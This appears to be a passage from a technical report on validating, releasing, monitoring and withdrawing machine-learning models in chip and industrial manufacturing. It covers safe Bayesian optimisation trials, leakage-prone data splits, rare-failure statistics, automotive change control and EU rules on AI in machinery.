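The trial closest to chip production used a positioning axis of a type common in the semiconductor industry. König, Krishnadas and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems*, tuned its controller under a vibration limit while changing the load and the length of each movement. They fixed β at 3, so the theoretical guarantee did not apply, but the settings their method identified never broke the limit in the comparison they report.

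A competing method interpolated between settings that the team had tested in advance on a grid. It often broke the limit. On a 6-millimetre movement, a length missing from the grid, it made the axis so unstable that it triggered the automatic emergency stop, which worked independently of the method choosing the settings.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several safety limits and used it to tune the steering controller of a test car. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path and avoid sharp swerves. The tracking score improved by 70 per cent in 15 trials with one adjustable parameter, and by another 28 per cent in 13 further trials with three parameters. The car never broke a safety limit. The team set the slope limits from expert knowledge and simulation. A communication fault sent some false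 measurements to the optimiser, and the guarantee does not cover measurements that are off by more than the assumed error.

Earlier results are similar. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang (2024) tuned an electric motor without breaking a hard limit on its signals. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reports a method that made violations much less likely than ordinary searches did, but did not rule them out.

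These experiments are too small to justify removing an interlock. If the 28 trials on the car were independent and equally risky, seeing no violations would still be compatible with a risk of about 10 per cent per trial. Even a valid SafeOpt guarantee with δ = 0.01 allows up to one search in 100 to try something unsafe. A fab that ran 20 searches a year could expect up to one unsafe search every five years, which the interlock would have to stop.

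## Testing and approving a model for production

An interlock limits the harm a bad model can do to people and equipment, but the model can still ruin wafers or send weak parts to a customer. A plant therefore needs an approval procedure that a model can fail. The steps, in order, are to:

1. state the decision the model will influence and the worst result of an error
2. write down the validated range
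3. choose the tests and the pass marks
4. run the model without letting it act
5. release it in steps
6. monitor it
7. define when to withdraw it.

### The decision and the validated range

The same model may need very different tests for different uses. For example, a fab might have a virtual metrology model that predicts film thickness. If engineers use it only to choose extra wafers to measure, an error wastes a measurement. If the fab uses it to skip measurements on chips for car brakes, an error could let a latent defect into a braking system. If it also sets a heater's power, an error could start a fire. The team should write down the worst result an error could cause with the other protections working, and the worst result with them failed.

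When the team writes down the validated range, it should also record which version of the model it tested. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025), a template for documenting industrial time-series models, recommends storing version identifiers for the data and code alongside every test result.

### A model that passed its test and failed in later production

On a circuit-board line, cameras measure the solder joints and flag suspicious ones for a person to inspect. Nearly all the flags are false alarms. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, trained models to dismiss false alarms before they reach the inspector. They decided in advance that a model had to dismiss at least 40 per cent of false alarms and miss at most 1 per cent of real defects.

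They put the data in time order and randomly split the first half 80/20 into training and test data for development. They divided the second half into five consecutive slices to imitate production after release. Two models met the targets on average in the random test. One was an ordinary random forest, and the other was a balanced version that gives the rare defects more influence in training. The table shows both models' results on the later slices, averaged over ten runs.

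| Slice of later production | Defects missed, balanced forest | Defects missed, ordinary forest | False alarms dismissed, balanced forest | False alarms dismissed, ordinary forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 14.6% | 48.7% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 15.0% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 10.9% | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 41.5% | 39.7% |

Both models missed more than five times the permitted share of defects in every slice, including the first. The measurements form clusters, and each cluster appears only for a certain period. A random split puts joints from every cluster into both the training and test data, but later production brings new clusters.

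Even on the random test, scores varied widely between runs. Pfab and Rothering score a run by the share of false alarms it dismisses if it stays within the 1 per cent limit, and give it zero or a slightly negative score if it does not. The two models averaged 0.42 and 0.61, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with about five of the ten runs meeting the limit for one model and about seven for the other. A pass mark should therefore apply to the version that the plant will install, not to an average over several versions.

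The plant also has to set the alarm threshold before the test. Another model, XGBoost, could dismiss 93 per cent of false alarms within the limit if someone chose its threshold after seeing the test answers. With a threshold set beforehand, its average score was 0.16. Accuracy would have been a useless pass mark, because a model that dismisses every alarm is 99.2 per cent accurate and finds no defects.

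### Splitting by time, lot, machine and material

A good test holds out whatever will be new when the model is in use. For most production models, that includes data from a later period. *TIP* (2017) used the first 70 per cent of 100,023 etched wafers for training and the latest 30 per cent for testing, and called this standard practice in chip making.

Splitting the data by time can still miss a change that comes after the test period. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* reports that, on the smaller Samsung data set, a fixed linear model's typical error rose from 0.17 in the first test period to 1.30 in the final 60 per cent of wafers, which included the jump in line width. On the larger data set, the error rose only from 1.09 to 1.14.

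Wafers from the same lot share a history, so they should all go in either the training data or the test data. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) divides its 804 wafers this way. Splitting by lot may not be enough, however. WM-811K, a public collection of maps showing which chips failed on each wafer, comes with a split in which no lot appears in both sets. Tolani (2026), in *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, still found 92 identical maps in both the training and the test data.

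Tolani also erased every failure from the maps and trained a network on the chip layout alone. It still identified the type of defect with an average F1 score of 0.38, compared with about 0.13 for guessing and 0.86 for a network given the full maps. Certain layouts probably come from products or processes that are prone to certain defects. A fab planning to use such a classifier on a new product should test it on layouts that were excluded from training, because the link between layout and defect type may not hold for the new product.

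Overlapping windows of sensor data need similar care, because a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. This happened in the laser study, and *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) also warns about it. Keeping each run entirely in one set avoids the problem. *Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling, based on a process-integrated single-sensor approach* (2024) does this for cutting tools, where each run lasts from a new tool to a worn-out one, and then tests its models on a second, less stable machine.

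The clearest comparison of several data splits comes from laboratory records of perovskite solar cells, which use a light-absorbing crystal other than silicon. In *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, Han and Zhou (2026) tested 13 models on 23,620 cells. Nearly two thirds of the cells had the same recorded recipe as another cell. For comparison, they built a lookup table that only returns the typical efficiency of cells with an identical recipe. Errors are in percentage points of efficiency.

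| Test data | Lowest error of the 13 models | Error of the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells | 1.97 | 2.64 |
| Recipes not in the training data | 2.40 | 3.79 |
| New publications | 2.83 | 3.70 |
| New institutions | 2.91 | 3.71 |
| Later years | 3.19 | 4.56 |

A new institution is roughly equivalent to a new plant or machine in a factory. The last row also reflects a change in the product, since the later cells were more efficient on average.

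Random splits also failed to identify the best model. Two random splits ranked models in much the same order, with a median correlation of 0.86, but the correlation between rankings from a random split and from a split that held out institutions was −0.25. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) found a similar problem outside manufacturing and reports the random-split result only as an upper bound.

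For surrogates and recipe models, it also matters which settings are held out for testing. *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems* (2026) recommends holding out the highest and lowest values of each setting and reporting the error on them separately from the error in the interior of the range.

Random splits are sometimes good enough. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 data sets, describes them as adequate for typical data without a time structure. *Machine-Learning Optimization of Detector-Grade Yield in High-Purity Germanium Crystal Growth* (2026) uses them for 48 crystals because each growth run was an independent trial. That is reasonable if nothing in the furnace aged between runs. Repeating the test in time order would be an easy way to check.

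### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a model has not failed in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials with one failure.

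The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand wafers make up only 120 lots, and if all the wafers in a lot tend to succeed or fail together, the bound is closer to 3/120, or 2.5 per cent.

This is a serious problem for models that change often. Gao and colleagues recommend retraining about every five batches. At three or four batches a week, each version of the model is in use for less than two weeks, while 3,000 batches would take 14 to 19 years. Five batches without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 45 per cent.

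The plant can instead test the retraining procedure. Engineers retrain the model at each past date on the data available then, and score its predictions for the next five batches. Pooling these scores gives a much larger sample. Merck's history would provide about 1,100 batches after the first 100 used for training, and no failures among them would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.3 per cent. The bound covers only the average failure rate of past versions under past conditions, so a new supplier could still make the next version much worse.

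### Shadow operation and staged release

In shadow operation, the model receives live data and records what it would have done, while the existing method keeps running the process. This exposes faults that may not appear in recorded data, such as late sensor readings or a changed unit. At Merck's pace, three months would cover about 45 batches and nine versions of the model. That is enough to find faults in the data system, but 45 batches without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent.

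Shadow operation is an open-loop test, so it cannot reveal errors that arise only when the model's output affects the process. It is also a weak test of recipe optimisers, because the plant cannot measure the results of recipes it does not run. Engineers have to try those recipes on test wafers, which is how the laser-dicing team discovered the corner cracks.

The first release should keep the possible loss small, for example by letting the model adjust one chamber within narrow limits while the fab measures every wafer. An error can then spoil about one wafer before someone sees it. If the fab started with 20 chambers and measured one wafer per lot, the same error could affect about 500 wafers. The fab should set a pass mark in advance for each extension and return the model to an earlier stage after a major change to it.

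### Monitoring and withdrawal

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a weekly cycle for factory models. Retraining starts when performance falls below a limit set for the plant, when equipment changes or when enough new data have accumulated. The cycle then compares several candidate models on past data and advances only the best one. That model's score will tend to overstate its performance, as with the best recipe in a surrogate search, so the final check needs recent data not used in the comparison.

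The monitor should trigger retraining before the product fails. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (De Menezes Rebello, 2026) argues that if a gas-separation plant starts retraining only after it breaks a limit, it keeps running outside its specification while it collects the new data. The paper instead proposes a trigger that compares current performance with the level reached just after the last optimisation. The trigger can also require the gap to last for several cycles, which reduces false alarms.

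Some models prevent the collection of data needed to monitor them. When the circuit-board model dismisses an alarm, nobody inspects the joint, so nobody learns whether it was defective. Pfab and Rothering suggest random checks, but these can take a lot of labour. Suppose the model dismisses 6,500 alarms, and ten of those joints are defective. Inspectors would have to recheck about 1,700 joints to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. That would use about a quarter of the labour the model had saved.

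The rule for withdrawing a model should specify a measurable limit, the person who acts on it and the method that replaces the model. Possible limits include a rise in interlock trips, too many inputs outside the validated range, or a missed defect of a kind the model was supposed to catch. The old method also has to remain usable, because a plant that has reassigned all its inspectors cannot quickly return to manual inspection.

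### Change control for car parts

A carmaker approves a chip made by a particular process, so the supplier cannot freely change that process afterwards. AEC-Q100, a standard from the Automotive Electronics Council (AEC), sets out stress tests for integrated circuits. According to the AEC's revision notes, it includes guidelines for choosing which tests to repeat after a process change. In 2021 the chip maker onsemi requalified a driver chip for car headlights because production had moved to another fab (onsemi, *AEC Q100 IC Device Semiconductor Component Qualification Summary*, 2021).

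J-STD-046 covers customer notification. In July 2016 it replaced JEDEC's *Customer Notification of Product/Process Changes by Solid-State Suppliers* (2011), which set procedures for classifying a change, notifying customers, handling their responses and keeping records. *Guideline for Customer Notifications* (2024), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, adds recommendations for the car industry on which changes need a notice and which tests should follow.

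Requalification tests use small samples. onsemi's *Final Product/Process Change Notification* (2018) lists several stress tests with no failures among 231 parts, including 2,016 hours of operation at 125 °C. By the 3/n rule, such a result puts the failure rate under those conditions below 1.3 per cent. The harsh conditions are meant to speed up wear, so passing is good evidence against a weakness shared by most parts. But if a new recipe made one part in 1,000 fail the test, a sample of 231 would pass 79 per cent of the time. An optimiser could cause this kind of weakness by increasing the scatter without changing the average.

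### Does an algorithm's change count?

Suppliers use a standard matrix to link each type of change to a notice and a set of tests. Analog Devices' *Delta Qualification Matrix* has entries for new wafer materials and diameters. It separates firmware updates that affect a chip's performance for the customer from bug fixes that do not. Instructions in a copy from the distributor Anglia require the supplier and customer to agree on a qualification plan for any change missing from the matrix.

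A recipe chosen by an algorithm should be judged in the same way as one chosen by a person, by whether it stays within the range the supplier qualified. If the supplier qualified an etch at 55 to 65 seconds, a run-to-run controller that moves the time from 60 to 61 seconds is carrying out the approved process, but a 75-second recipe is a process change.

Small changes can add up. If each retrained model lengthens the etch by 0.2 seconds, 50 versions will lengthen it by 10 seconds, although no single change looks important. Engineers should therefore compare each new recipe with both the previous recipe and the one they originally qualified.

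If retrained models are treated like firmware, a new version needs only an internal record when its inputs, its job and the range of recipes it can choose all stay the same. A fab that replaces a physical measurement with the model should treat this as a process change even if the recipe is identical, because the measurement was part of the evidence that the part is sound. Suppliers and customers would do better to agree on these rules before the first release than to argue about each version.

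### Standards for AI in safety functions

The main international guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. A recipe optimiser behind an ordinary interlock is an example of the second. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but does not set requirements that a product can be certified against.

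A successor series, TS 22440, is meant to fill that gap. Part 1 covers the requirements, according to a 2024 ISO/IEC project entry, and BSI describes the series as a guide for developers of safety-related systems, with specific details on machine learning. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Until the series is complete, a manufacturer that puts a learned model inside a safety function has to base much of its safety case on general safety standards and their integrity levels.

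### EU law on machinery and AI

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, postponing those duties and changing how they apply to machinery.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification |
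| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, and the deadline for new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

Before the amendment, a machine with a high-risk AI safety component would have come under the detailed rules of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Now only a few articles of the AI Act apply to it directly. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two. The Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements will apply from January 2027, so they will cover safety components with AI in the meantime.

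The duties depend on what the model does. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that only raises etch yield, on equipment protected by independent gas and temperature interlocks, should therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, but one that controls when a toxic gas is shut off performs a safety function.

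A furnace optimiser is harder to classify. If it fails, an interlock should cut the power, but the provisions do not specify whether to assess the danger with or without the interlock working. It is also unclear how to treat equipment damage, since the definition of a safety component includes danger to property but the exception refers only to health and safety. A cautious manufacturer would assess the failure without the interlock first, then document why the interlock is enough.

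Models that keep learning may need special attention. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* identifies "self-evolving" systems as the key case under the Machinery Regulation, which also covers software that works as a safety component.

These laws mainly protect people near the machine. The rules on changes to automotive parts protect more directly against a yield model letting a weak chip into a car. A model can therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules and still need a customer's approval.

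### Stricter approval or faster updates

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the decision to take machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. It argues that strong safety requirements are necessary, not an administrative burden, where AI protects workers from injury. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the same decision in *AI omnibus* (2026), and estimates that it saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. The effect on workers depends largely on requirements that the Commission has yet to write. If these match the AI Act's, as the amendment says they must, workers will lose little protection once the new requirements apply.

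The circuit-board study supports stricter approval inside a plant, because both models passed a conventional test and then failed from the first slice of later production. But the Merck study shows that slow approval can also cause bad predictions. If every retrained version needed six months of review, the plant would update its model about as rarely as on the 100-batch schedule, which improved the predictions only a little.

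For a model that optimises yield, the plant can avoid most of this conflict by approving the retraining procedure once. Each new version would then have to pass automatic tests on recent batches and stay within fixed recipe limits, with a full review only if the inputs, the validated range or the job changed. For a model that performs a safety function, the thousands of trials behind the old version do not automatically count for a new one, so the plant should freeze the model and repeat the safety tests before replacing it.
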